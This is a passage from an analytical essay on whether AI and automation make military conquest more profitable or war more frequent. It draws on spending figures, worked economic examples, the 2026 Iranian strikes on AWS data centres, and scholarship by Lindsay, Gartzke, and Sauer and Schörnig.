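Under this formula, the important question about AI is whether it raises military prowess faster than civilian productivity. An impressive new weapon is not enough to show that it does, because the same technology may have made civilian work even more valuable. Military prowess has no standard measure, so spending is the natural place to start, as it was for Coe and Markowitz.

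Companies worldwide invested $252.3 billion in AI in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute. The total more than doubled to $581.7 billion in 2025, according to AI to ROI's *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*, which cites the survey's next edition. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) attributes $285.9 billion of this to private investment in the United States. By comparison, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones for the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025.

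Civilian spending grew again in 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) expects Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investment that year, based on the companies' own guidance. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI, and some of the resulting data centres will serve military customers.

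The Pentagon wanted a much bigger increase. For fiscal 2027 it requested $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy, and logistics under attack, and $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology, and advanced systems such as uncrewed aircraft that fly with piloted jets. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports these figures and the previous year's smaller request. The administration also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

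Funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would have risen from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) said this might be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme. But these figures exaggerate the growth because, according to a Pentagon official who spoke to Task & Purpose, the request brought spending on all uncrewed systems together for the first time.

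Congress has not accepted the plan. The administration had put most of the money for drones and AI infrastructure into a separate $350 billion package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. House appropriators called this "risky and uncoordinated." Their own bill provides $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group and $1.4 billion for a task force that works on small drones and defences against them, as MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports. The Senate committee's bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. In December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the separate package was probably no longer viable, though he still hoped to find the money through "different vehicles," according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

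| Period | Civilian spending | Pentagon spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI | $16.5 billion requested for autonomous and counter-drone systems, fiscal 2026 | 17 to 1 |
| 2026, as the Pentagon requested | $720–740 billion of capital spending by four companies | About $121 billion for drones, related weapons and AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | 6 to 1 |
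| 2026, under the Senate bill | The same | $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems | Nearly 120 to 1 |

These ratios are rough. The 2025 row counts investment in AI companies, while the 2026 rows count the capital spending of four large firms, so the table does not show a trend. The Senate figure also leaves out software such as Maven and any AI in other programmes.

The civilian lead in dollars is also weaker evidence about growth rates than it seems, because the civilian economy is so much larger than the military. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the defense budget at 3.22 percent of GDP, so the rest of the economy is about 30 times as large. In 2025 civilian AI investment was 17 times as large as the Pentagon's AI request, so the military was planning to spend more on AI relative to its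 size than the civilian economy did. The full 2027 request would have put the military much further ahead on this measure, but the Senate's drone money alone would leave it well behind.

Coe and Markowitz's comparison of total investment makes most sense for spending on discoveries, such as new training methods. A new method can improve every AI system that uses it, and an economy that invests 17 times as much may discover more such methods. Spending relative to the size of the economy matters more for drones and data centres, because each serves a limited number of users and a larger economy needs more of them to get the same benefit.

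Investment can also fail to raise productivity. PYMNTS calculates in *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* that the same four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. In a November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. If customers never pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres, the civilian lead in spending will overstate the lead in productivity.

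### The case that civilian gains run ahead

Some of the civilian gains are already measurable. Studies collected in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found that AI raised productivity by 14 to 15 percent in customer support and 26 percent in software development, and raised marketing output by 50 percent. The gains were largest in structured work that is easy to check and smaller in tasks that need deeper reasoning. By early 2026, American consumers were also getting an estimated $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it.

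Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, gives a reason to expect less from AI in war. Lindsay divides decisions into data, prediction, judgment and action, and argues that modern AI mainly automates prediction. A weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but deciding whether to take an umbrella also requires judging how much you mind getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable because they complement it.

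Companies can get good data and set clear goals because they operate within stable institutions. A ride-sharing firm can automate its routes and billing because it has standardised maps and records of earlier trips, and it leaves the driver to handle crowded streets. Wars, by contrast, are rare and unlike one another, and the enemy can corrupt the data and deliberately does things that are not in it. Even officers and politicians on the same side often disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

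The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up eight conditions for automating a task, which Lindsay applies to war. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of digital examples and clear feedback. It should not require long chains of reasoning, detailed explanations or physical skill. Errors should be tolerable, and the pattern the software learns should not change quickly. Lindsay thinks almost all of these conditions are hard to meet in war. Tolerance for error is the easiest, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss. Slow change is especially difficult, because if AI speeds up a war, its training data will go out of date sooner.

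The computer scientist David Parnas raised a related problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. He argued that military software becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, and that they would have no chance to do so during a nuclear attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

Lindsay therefore expects military AI to do best in logistics, administration, medicine and intelligence analysis, which resemble civilian work. He also expects armed forces that rely on AI to need more people, since someone has to maintain the systems and obtain the data. That would limit m and could also raise the relevant y, because software engineers and advanced chips have some of the most valuable alternative uses in the economy.

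If AI raised civilian productivity by 50 percent and military prowess by 20 percent, the conqueror of the oil field would need about 83,000 workers instead of 100,000, but each of them would have produced $150,000 a year in civilian work. The cost would rise from $10 billion to $12.5 billion, turning the $2 billion profit into a $500 million loss. If the country had 10 million workers, the war would take 0.83 percent of its income, down from 1 percent, so the country could afford the conquest more easily even though it would lose money on it.

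Parts of Lindsay's argument are out of date. He treated long reasoning that relies on background knowledge as a barrier, but military staff now use language models in Maven to draft courses of action. Data is not always scarce either, since years of drone warfare in Ukraine have produced a great deal of it.

His distinction between a task and a war holds up better. In exercises, Maven let the US Army do its targeting with about a hundredth of the staff. But if targeting staff make up 1 percent of an army, replacing nearly all of them saves only about 1 percent of its people. Faster targeting can also make aircraft and artillery more useful, which matters more than the savings in staff. But m in the formula has to cover everything involved in taking and holding territory, and the unresolved war with Iran shows that destroying targets quickly is only part of that.

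The Pentagon's buying practices cause further delays. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" and of how slowly the armed forces had applied lessons from recent wars.

### The case that civilian AI converts easily to war

Because most innovation is civilian, Coe and Markowitz infer that conquest has become less profitable. The inference is weaker if armed forces can quickly adopt civilian inventions. American carmakers had to retool their factories to build tanks and bombers in the Second World War, but many AI products need much less adaptation. Russia's V2U attack drone identifies targets with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a chip sold commercially for robots. Developers of open-weight language models publish the models' internal parameters, so anyone can download the models and adapt them for military use.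 Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times.

Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on AI partnerships at Google Cloud and on military hardware at Airbus, makes the fullest version of this argument in an article for the British think tank RUSI. According to a summary on Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, he argues that military power will depend on combining AI with robotics and manufacturing the resulting systems in large numbers. Urbanski thinks China is best placed to do this.

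China has a large lead in manufacturing. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54 percent of the world total, according to Stanford HAI. Factories in the United States installed 32,200, and those in Germany installed 26,982. Chinese firms also had close to 90 percent of the market for humanoid robots in 2025. Two of them, Unitree and AgiBot, each sold more than 5,000, while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500.

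Urbanski argues that civilian robot production matters to the military mainly because of the components. Military drones, boats and four-legged robots use the same kinds of batteries, sensors and actuators (the motors that move a machine's parts) as civilian robots, so a country that makes these components by the million for factories and consumers can send some of them to its armed forces. The civilian robots themselves matter less, because industrial arms are bolted to the factory floor and a few thousand humanoids would be a small force. Urbanski expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies, which is closer to civilian work than combat is.

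China's civilian AI spending is also harder to separate from state policy. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, less than 5% of the American figure. But Stanford HAI warns that this figure probably understates China's total AI investment, because government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

Easy conversion from civilian to military use does not by itself lower the cost of conquest. A factory that switches to making drones for the army stops making something that customers would have bought. If every civilian advance raised m and y by the same percentage, the cost, F × y / m, would not change. It falls only if the technology raises m by a larger percentage than y.

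This is plausible even for robots that make many mistakes. Stanford researchers found that AI-powered robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks, which makes them nearly useless as household help. But a one-way drone that misses half the time can still be a bargain if it costs a few hundred dollars and its target costs millions. Lindsay thought tolerance for error was the only condition for automation that war might meet. That tolerance could let armed forces benefit from unreliable machines years before most civilians do.

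Suppose AI still raises productivity by 50 percent but also doubles military effectiveness. The conqueror of the oil field now needs only 50,000 workers, who would otherwise each have produced $150,000 a year. The annual cost falls from $10 billion to $7.5 billion, and the profit rises from $2 billion to $4.5 billion.

That result assumes the defender does not respond. If the defender converts its own factories and doubles the force required to conquer it, the cost rises to $15 billion and the conqueror loses $3 billion a year. Ukraine is perhaps the best example of a country using rapid conversion to resist conquest. It produced nearly five million drones in 2025, and its Saker Scout drones can recognise 64 types of military equipment and continue an attack after losing their radio link.

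Conversion would help a conqueror most if its opponent could not convert too. China has an advantage here that robot counts do not measure. It produces 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and actuators, and it has tightened export controls on rare earths since 2025. More than 80,000 components in about 1,900 American weapons systems depend on minerals that China controls. China could withhold these materials to limit the growth of F while raising its own prowess, at least until its opponents found other suppliers.

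Nobody knows how much military capability China would gain from this. The United States still leads in software for autonomous machines, through companies such as Waymo and Tesla, and China's armed forces last fought a war in 1979. Vision of Humanity reports that China now trains robots for combat at special centres. This may supply some of the missing experience, but training grounds cannot reproduce an enemy who is trying to make the robots fail.

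## Whether conquest would pay if AI did most of the work

The cost formula covers only what a conqueror spends, but AI could also change what the conqueror gains. Most of a modern economy's income goes to people for their work, and occupiers have trouble collecting it. If machines did the work instead, more of the income might come from things an army can seize and keep.

People make this argument mainly in posts on internet forums, and a few scholars have raised parts of it in passing. It usually runs as follows:

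1. Conquering a modern economy does not pay, because most of its value lies in people's skills and cooperation.
2. AI and robots will take over most of the work.
3. Value will then move to land, energy, minerals and computing equipment.
4. A conqueror can seize these and run them without the population.
5. Conquest will therefore pay again.

In a typical version of the argument, the United States annexes Mexico. Today the United States gains from trading with Mexicans, and ruling them by force would destroy much of what they produce. If AI could do their work more cheaply, an American government could take the land and minerals and bring its own machines. It would then have no economic reason to keep the population alive, which makes this scenario grimmer than an occupation that depends on what its subjects produce.

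Supporters of the view that AI would make conquest pay see this as a return to older conditions, in which states gained more from conquest than from investment. By rough estimates, investment raised Roman output per person by perhaps 25 percent over three centuries, while conquest multiplied the number of people under Roman rule by about twelve.

In an essay about who will own the future, AI researcher Christiano argues that people are the world's most important resource, and that nobody who is rich today can control what the next generation does. If cheap machine intelligence pushed wages below the cost of living, value would lie in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, which owners can control much more fully. He calls the idea plausible but far from certain. He is writing about lasting fortunes, not war, but property that owners can hold without anyone's cooperation may also be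 easier for a conqueror to keep.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts that most income would go to owners of capital and land if labour's share shrank and governments did not redistribute. It warns that some actors might secure rare earths, chip materials and sites for power stations before others recognise their importance. These actors could do so through exclusive deals and land purchases, without using military force.

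### A worked example

Suppose a country produces 100 a year. Workers receive 60, owners of capital receive 30, and the remaining 10 is resource rent. A conqueror keeps 10 percent of the labour income, 30 percent of the capital income and 80 percent of the rent. It collects 6 + 9 + 8, or 23.

After automation, labour income falls to 5, capital income rises to 55 and resource rent rises to 40. The conqueror takes the same percentage of each as before, so it now collects 0.5 + 16.5 + 32, or 49. This is more than double what it collected before automation, although the country produces no more than before.

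All these numbers are invented, so it matters which ones produce the result. The table changes the assumptions and keeps everything else the same.

| Assumption | Takings before automation | Takings after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 23 | 49 |
| The conqueror can keep 50% of labour income | 47 | 51 |
| All the income that workers lose goes to capital, and rent stays at 10 | 23 | 34 |
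| The conqueror keeps only 10% of capital income after automation | 23 | 38 |
| Rent stays at 10, and the conqueror keeps only 10% of capital income after automation | 23 | 17 |
| After automation, the conqueror keeps 10% of capital income and 40% of rent | 23 | 22 |

Most of the increase in the conqueror's takings comes from resource rent. In the original example, total takings rise by 26, with those from rent rising by 24, those from capital rising by 7.5 and those from labour falling by 5.5. If the conqueror can keep only a tenth of the income from captured machines, automation makes conquest more attractive only if rent rises from 10 to at least 19.

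The argument also depends on how much conquerors collect today. The starting figure of 23 is close to the one-fifth that Krugman's figures imply for the Nazi conquests, but Liberman's estimate of one-half is closer to the 47 in the second row. If Liberman is right, automation changes little, because ruthless conquerors already collect most of what it would offer them.

These figures do not account for the cost of the war or of supporting residents. If the conqueror paid residents 20 a year, a third of their old wages, its takings after automation would fall from 49 to 29. Russia pays pensions in the regions it has annexed, but a conqueror willing to let people starve would save the money.

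### How far income has moved by 2026

The American economy still looks much more like the example before automation. Workers received 52.9 percent of output as pay and benefits in the second quarter of 2026, down from 53.7 percent in the first and the lowest share since the official series began in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low*. That is nearly 3 points below this decade's average of about 55.6 percent, which is reported in UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%*.

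A fall of 0.8 points in one quarter is fast, but at that rate labour's share would take about 15 years to reach 5 percent. The quarterly figures are also uncertain. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reported a first estimate of 54.1 percent for early 2026, which was later revised to 53.7. That revision was half as large as the next quarter's fall.

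AI is probably not the main cause of the fall in labour's share of income so far. That share has been falling for decades as unions weakened and manufacturers moved jobs abroad. American unemployment was 4.2 percent in September. Goldman Sachs analysts quoted by UA.News think AI could eventually affect a quarter of all working hours, but they expect it to displace only 6 to 7 percent of jobs while firms adopt it, if it raises productivity by 15 percent. But the past trend could be a poor guide if robots suddenly improve or if AI does whole jobs instead of parts of them.

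Even a large fall in labour's share would not show that value had moved to things an army can take. America's 500 largest companies by revenue made $2.1 trillion in profit in 2025, some of it from patents, brands and software. A patent is worth little to a conqueror if foreign courts refuse to enforce it, and customers can stop buying from a stolen brand.

Resource rents could rise a lot if machines become easy to make. If robots can build more robots and data centres, competition will drive down the income from each one, and more income will go to the owners of things robots can't make more of, such as ore deposits and good sites for power stations. But high rents also encourage people to look for new deposits and cheaper substitutes. And if advanced chips remain the bottleneck, the income will go to the owners of chips and chip factories, which are much easier to ruin than a copper deposit.

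### Data centres as spoils and as targets

Iran showed in 2026 how easy it is to ruin a data centre. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon.

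The strikes started fires and damaged the buildings. The authorities cut the power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages disrupted banking and payments. AWS divides each region into separate clusters of data centres so that customers can keep working if one cluster fails. But in April a second cluster in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline.

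AWS spent months trying to recover lost data and services. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on September 15 AWS announced it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE clusters. Earlier that month, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, more than 130 computing services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored five at each.

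Iran was trying to do damage rather than capture anything, so the attacks don't show what an invading army would find. They do show how little force a losing defender would need to ruin what the invader wants to capture. The defender's own staff could ruin it more thoroughly than a few drones from across the Gulf. In the example, this would bring the conqueror's share of capital income closer to 10 percent than 30.

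Customers can also move their data and software out of a data centre faster than skilled workers can flee. After the March strike, AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move, and most had done so before its region there failed in April, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. An invader arriving in May would have found few customers left. Losing them matters less if the invader wants the chips to run its own AI models, which requires only electricity and spare parts.

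Data centres built for AI would be more valuable to capture but easier to attack. They tend to be much larger than the sites Iran hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, including the chips. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt complex with OpenAI as its first tenant, but by September OpenAI had not signed a lease. Emirati officials have discussed building underground and putting drone defences nearby. An expert quoted by Hindustan Times compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, saying that hitting two would scare the others off.

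Some companies have stayed in the Gulf. Microsoft is building a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and both Microsoft and Amazon still plan to open sites in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. But the region's plentiful land and energy are worth less to a data-centre company when missiles can reach its sites. A conqueror that seized a site would face the same problem if its enemies remained in range.

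*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) anticipated both ways in which this equipment could cause conflict. States might fight to obtain data centres, chip plants and raw materials, or they might find war more tempting because an attacker could do great harm just by hitting data centres. So far the evidence supports the second concern. Iran hurt its enemies and their hosts by attacking data centres, without occupying any of the UAE.

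Gartzke gives a reason to expect more attacks of this kind. When machines do the fighting, a state that loses its robots can build more, so defeating them does little to decide the war. The side that wins a battle will therefore want to capture or destroy the factories. Territory matters less than it did when armies depended on farms and large populations. A state that only wants to keep its rival weak can bomb the factories without occupying any land.

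### Model weights and chip plants

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. They are a poor reason to invade, even though they may be among the most valuable things in a data centre. A spy can copy them over a network without an army, while an invasion warns the owner and may give them enough time to delete the weights. Even if the invader gets a copy, the owner can keep running the model from another country.

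If armed forces were highly automated, a state might also achieve some of the aims of conquest through theft. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack on such forces could give the attacker control of them, whereas most attacks only destroy them. A state that could take over its rival's drones would have less need to defeat them in battle.

Chip plants are harder to copy, so the argument fits them better. They are also what Van Evera calls cumulative resources, which help a conqueror defend its gains or seize more. A conqueror could use captured chips to run weapons, plan operations or speed up research. But Brooks points out that the manufacturing sectors with the most cumulative resources tend to be those in which firms have spread production across the most countries.

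Advanced chip plants depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, which also matters for deterrence over Taiwan. A conqueror whose AI could do the engineers' jobs would still lack any replacement part that a Dutch company refused to ship. It would need AI good enough to recreate the foreign suppliers' products too, and a country with AI that good could build a chip plant at home.

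The same reply applies to the idea that robots could quickly rebuild whatever a war destroys. Fast rebuilding would make a ruined country more valuable to a conqueror, but it would also make new factories cheap everywhere. Only things that nobody could build would still be worth fighting over, so the gain from conquest would again be resource rent.

### Occupation by machine

AI could help conquerors without replacing workers if it made people easier to control. Gartzke thinks the large number of people needed for occupation helped end European colonialism. Modern weapons did not solve this problem because, as he puts it, "heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control." Powerful states found it cheaper to let local dictators govern.

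Cheap ground robots could make occupation easier by patrolling and doing other routine work. Gartzke suggests they might even let states run an occupation from afar, citing the remote-controlled systems Israel uses to patrol its borders. A state might then conquer territory for plunder, or to keep resources from a rival. AI could also read messages and watch camera feeds, work that would once have required thousands of police officers.

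Automation would also prevent the economic damage that Van Evera expected from policing a high-technology society. If the economy no longer depended on the residents, the occupier could cut off their internet access without losing much output.

Better surveillance could make conquest more profitable before automation does. If it let a conqueror keep half of labour income instead of a tenth, takings in the unautomated economy would rise from 23 to 47, almost as much as replacing the workers would bring. That estimate is probably too high, because cameras would not solve Brooks's problem of supervising researchers, and an AI system that could tell when researchers were holding back their best ideas might also be able to do their jobs.

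There is also little evidence that machines can hold hostile territory. Watching a border is easier than governing a city, and even border systems can fail badly. On October 7, 2023, Hamas used drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns along Israel's fence with Gaza before its fighters crossed. An automated economy could be especially vulnerable to sabotage because much of its output would depend on a few power lines and cooling systems. An occupier would have to protect every one of them, since a small resistance group would need to reach only one.

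Gartzke suggests that automated war might be less cruel to the conquered in one respect. Some armies have expelled or killed civilians partly to stop an enemy from raising new soldiers, and armies would have less reason to do so if soldiers no longer mattered, though they would not gain a reason to protect civilians. The annexation of Mexico in the forum version suggests that automation could also make conquest crueler, since people who neither work nor fight would be of no use to the conqueror but would still occupy land.

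### Evidence from states that live off land

The best historical evidence for the argument concerns the conqueror's economy. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) measures how much states have depended on rents from land over the past 200 years. States that depend more on these rents have a stronger economic motive to hold territory and to invest in the forces that secure it. The study finds that these states compete for territory more often, in all 160 of its statistical models and in both democracies and autocracies. It suggests that conquest declined partly because fewer states now depend heavily on land rents.

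Automation might reverse that change if it raised the share of income that comes from land, energy and minerals. The finding about democracies is worrying because it means voters may not restrain a government whose economy depends on land. But the 160 models all draw on the same two centuries of history, so they are not independent tests, and no state in that period had an automated economy.

The finding also depends on who receives the income. If most of it went to the owners of chips, robots and factories, automated states would be producers, the kind of state that *Productive Pacifists* expects to seek less territory. *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* (Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon 2019) found that states less reliant on land rents were less likely to fight over territory but invested more in forces that could operate far away. Its theory is that these states want access to distant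 markets. An automated state that got most of its income from factories might therefore build a larger navy without wanting to annex territory.

### Building or buying instead of seizing

A state that wants more computing power can usually build it. Amazon has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). If Amazon spent it all on AI data centres at $50 billion per gigawatt, it would get 4.4 gigawatts, nearly as much as the whole complex planned for Abu Dhabi. By mid-October, the Iran war had cost the Pentagon almost as much as another gigawatt would, even though the United States had not occupied Iran.

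Fast growth would make building at home even more attractive. Suppose the conqueror's own economy also produces 100 a year and could grow by 30 percent a year. After two years it would produce 169, an increase of 69, which is more than the 49 it could take from its neighbour. But the machines it sent to war could not also build factories at home. This is the opportunity cost in Coe and Markowitz's *Crude Calculations* (2021), and it would remain even if no humans worked or fought.

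Building at home stops being an alternative to conquest when a country's growth is limited by a resource it lacks. The country could still buy the resource, or invest in mines and power stations abroad, but a seller might refuse, as China has partly done by restricting its exports of rare earths. Automation would do most to revive conquest if every automated economy needed a resource that had no substitute, and the few places that held it would not sell.

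Even then, the stronger state might get what it wanted through threats. Suppose it would win a war with probability 0.6 and the fighting would cost it the equivalent of 10 a year. The war would be worth 3.8 a year to it with takings of 23 (0.6 × 23 − 10), and 19.4 with takings of 49. The larger takings make its threats more credible, and the weaker state could keep the peace by handing over a bit more than 19.4 a year.

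A victim that pays a conqueror in money can pay again next year from the same mines and power stations. If it gives up the mines and power stations instead, it loses the means to build its own robots and the conqueror gains them, so the next demand will be harder to refuse. The victim has little reason to believe a promise to stop there, and may prefer to fight while it still can. An economy that runs on land, energy and computing equipment might therefore make commitment problems worse, because the assets most worth demanding would also help the conqueror win the next war.

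## Whether replacing soldiers with machines makes war cheaper and more frequent

AI could make war more attractive by reducing the attacker's losses, even if territory becomes no more valuable. A government that sends drones instead of pilots risks fewer deaths among its own people. Gartzke expects such governments to use force more often. He also expects the fighting to be less decisive, and opponents to attack civilians when they can no longer reach soldiers.

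### Lower costs for the attacker and for both sides

Gartzke's premise is that states compromise because they fear what they would lose in a war. He argues that machines reduce that fear and let a government act without first building political support at home. He expects rivals to use small amounts of force against each other almost continuously, with some risk that a skirmish grows into a larger conflict.

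In the bargaining model, cheaper fighting makes a state more willing to risk war for a better deal, but it is not enough to cause a war, because some deal would still be better for both sides than fighting. In the earlier example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning and did not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. A could safely demand 0.7, or demand 0.9 and have to fight if B's cost was 0.1.

Suppose A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B's cost is high. If war costs A 0.1, the bigger demand has an expected value of 0.66 (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5), which is less than 0.7, so A asks for 0.7 and keeps the peace. If machines cut A's cost to zero, the bigger demand's expected value rises to 0.72 (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6), so A makes that demand and accepts a 60 percent chance of war.

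The result is different if machines make war cheaper for B as well. If they halve every cost, A would lose 0.05 in a war and B would lose either 0.05 or 0.15. A can then demand 0.65 without risking war. Demanding 0.75 has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.63, so A chooses the smaller demand and avoids war, as it did before either side had machines. In this model, cutting every cost by the same proportion never changes A's decision.

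Making war cheaper for both sides is more dangerous when they disagree about their chances of winning. If A puts its own chance at 0.6 and B puts A's chance at 0.5, they can still agree on a deal as long as war would cost them a combined 0.1 or more of the value of what they are disputing. If new weapons cut that combined cost from 0.2 to 0.05, they would no longer have room to settle. Disagreements like this are likely when both armies rely on new software that neither has seen the other use.

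### When only one side has machines

Gartzke's early examples of one-sided automated war are American drone operations in Pakistan and Yemen. The side with the machines can destroy almost anything it finds at little risk to its own people, but it has trouble convincing its opponent that it will keep fighting.

He explains the problem with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation, and the citizens the computer counts as dead walk into disintegration booths. Such a war would show how much each planet was willing to suffer, but not whose weapons worked. Fighting with robots does show that the robots work, but a government that risks only equipment may not care very much about winning, and may even have started the war only because it looked cheap.

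In Gartzke's account, cheap fighting leads to long wars because it gives a determined opponent reason to hold out. The opponent avoids open battle, which it would lose, and tries to make the war last until the stronger side loses interest.

The weaker side also needs some way to hurt its opponent. In 1993 the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid's forces killed 18 Americans in Mogadishu, and President Clinton withdrew US troops from the country. Shooting down 18 drones would probably not have had that effect. If there are no soldiers to attack, the remaining targets are leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians, which the weaker side can reach through bombing or terrorism.

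Gartzke thinks war could become less frequent in some places and more frequent in others. Opponents who care less about the dispute may give in once they know they would lose, but governments may also start using force in places they used to leave alone. This makes his prediction about frequency hard to test, since a fall in the number of wars in one region would not count against it.

### When both sides have machines

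If both sides fight with machines, they might in principle agree to accept the result of a robot battle. Gartzke thinks they would do this only when the stakes are small. The loser would lose equipment it could replace, and nothing on the battlefield would force it to accept the winner's terms. In 1991, more than five weeks of air attacks did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait, and it took a ground invasion to drive his army out.

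Equipment losses are also fairly predictable. If each side can estimate what the other's robots are worth, they should be able to strike a deal without fighting. A war that starts anyway is probably about something harder to measure, such as how many deaths each side would accept. The two sides would learn little about that from a battle between machines.

The winner could respond by bombing the loser's factories, but the loser could still refuse to surrender. Gartzke expects the winner to target civilians next. He compares this with the Second World War, which Britain and the United States entered with heavy bombers that they hoped would spare them the casualties of another trench war. Their crews could rarely hit a particular factory, so the Allies ended up bombing whole cities and killing very large numbers of civilians.

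The same history is a reason to doubt that attacks on civilians decide wars. Germany kept fighting under heavy bombing until Allied armies overran it. Gartzke credits the atomic bombs with changing the Japanese government's mind, but historians still disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. An attacker might therefore kill many civilians and be no closer to a settlement.

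Gartzke also considers whether automated forces might become too valuable to risk in battle. In the First World War, Britain and Germany kept their expensive battle fleets mostly in port because each feared losing them. States that depended on robot armies for their survival might hold them back in the same way. That could deter war altogether or return the fighting to human soldiers.

### Why drones appeal to democracies

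Reducing casualties should matter most to elected leaders, because few people in a dictatorship can punish the ruler for a soldier's death. Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, use this to argue that drones make democracies readier to fight. They start from Immanuel Kant's view that citizens would be very cautious about starting a war they had to fight in and pay for. Many scholars have read this as a reason to expect democracies to be peaceful, but Sauer and Schörnig point out that cautious citizens can still choose war if the burden on them falls far enough.

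Sauer and Schörnig describe three reasons drones appeal to democratic governments. Drones seem cheaper than piloted aircraft, they keep soldiers out of danger, and they can watch a target for hours before firing, which should make it easier to spare civilians and obey the laws of war. These advantages matter most in what Sauer and Schörnig call wars of choice, such as humanitarian interventions, where the public tolerates few casualties because its own survival is not at stake.

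One of their examples is the 2011 air campaign in Libya. The Obama administration argued that it did not need authorisation from Congress under the War Powers Act, partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. In that case, low risk weakened a legal check on war as well as a political one.

Sauer and Schörnig's statistical evidence is weaker. Of the 34 countries that had medium or heavy drones in 2011, 24 were democracies. But more than half of all countries were democracies by the same measure, and rich countries, which can more easily afford drones, are more likely to be democratic. Sauer and Schörnig answer that money does not explain why the US Army cancelled an advanced helicopter in 2004 and bought slower, less stealthy drones instead. Democracies did not keep their lead. More than 80 countries now operate military drones, and Iran, Russia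 and China are among the most important producers.

They also doubt that the advantages will last. One Predator or Reaper can need as many as 170 people to launch, fly and repair it and to handle the images it collects. Rivals can copy the technology without making the early mistakes themselves, which could lead to arms races that leave everyone less safe.

Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested whether drones make voters more willing to go to war. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market and randomly assigned each to read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories differed in the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its purpose (fighting terrorists, stopping mass killings, restraining a hostile state or protecting a friendly government from its internal opponents).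 About 300 people read each story and rated their support for the attack on a four-point scale.

Drones got more support than ground troops for all four purposes, and more than piloted aircraft for all but stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. The gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between men and women, and no larger than the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip the balance when the public is closely divided but would not make an unpopular war popular.

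The experiment may even overstate the effect, because the drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk, while the stories about ground troops did not mention the danger. Readers also gave their opinion before any fighting, and voters who approve of a drone strike at first may feel differently after months of retaliation and high fuel prices. And presidents do not have to follow opinion polls, particularly if they can escape most of a war's consequences themselves.

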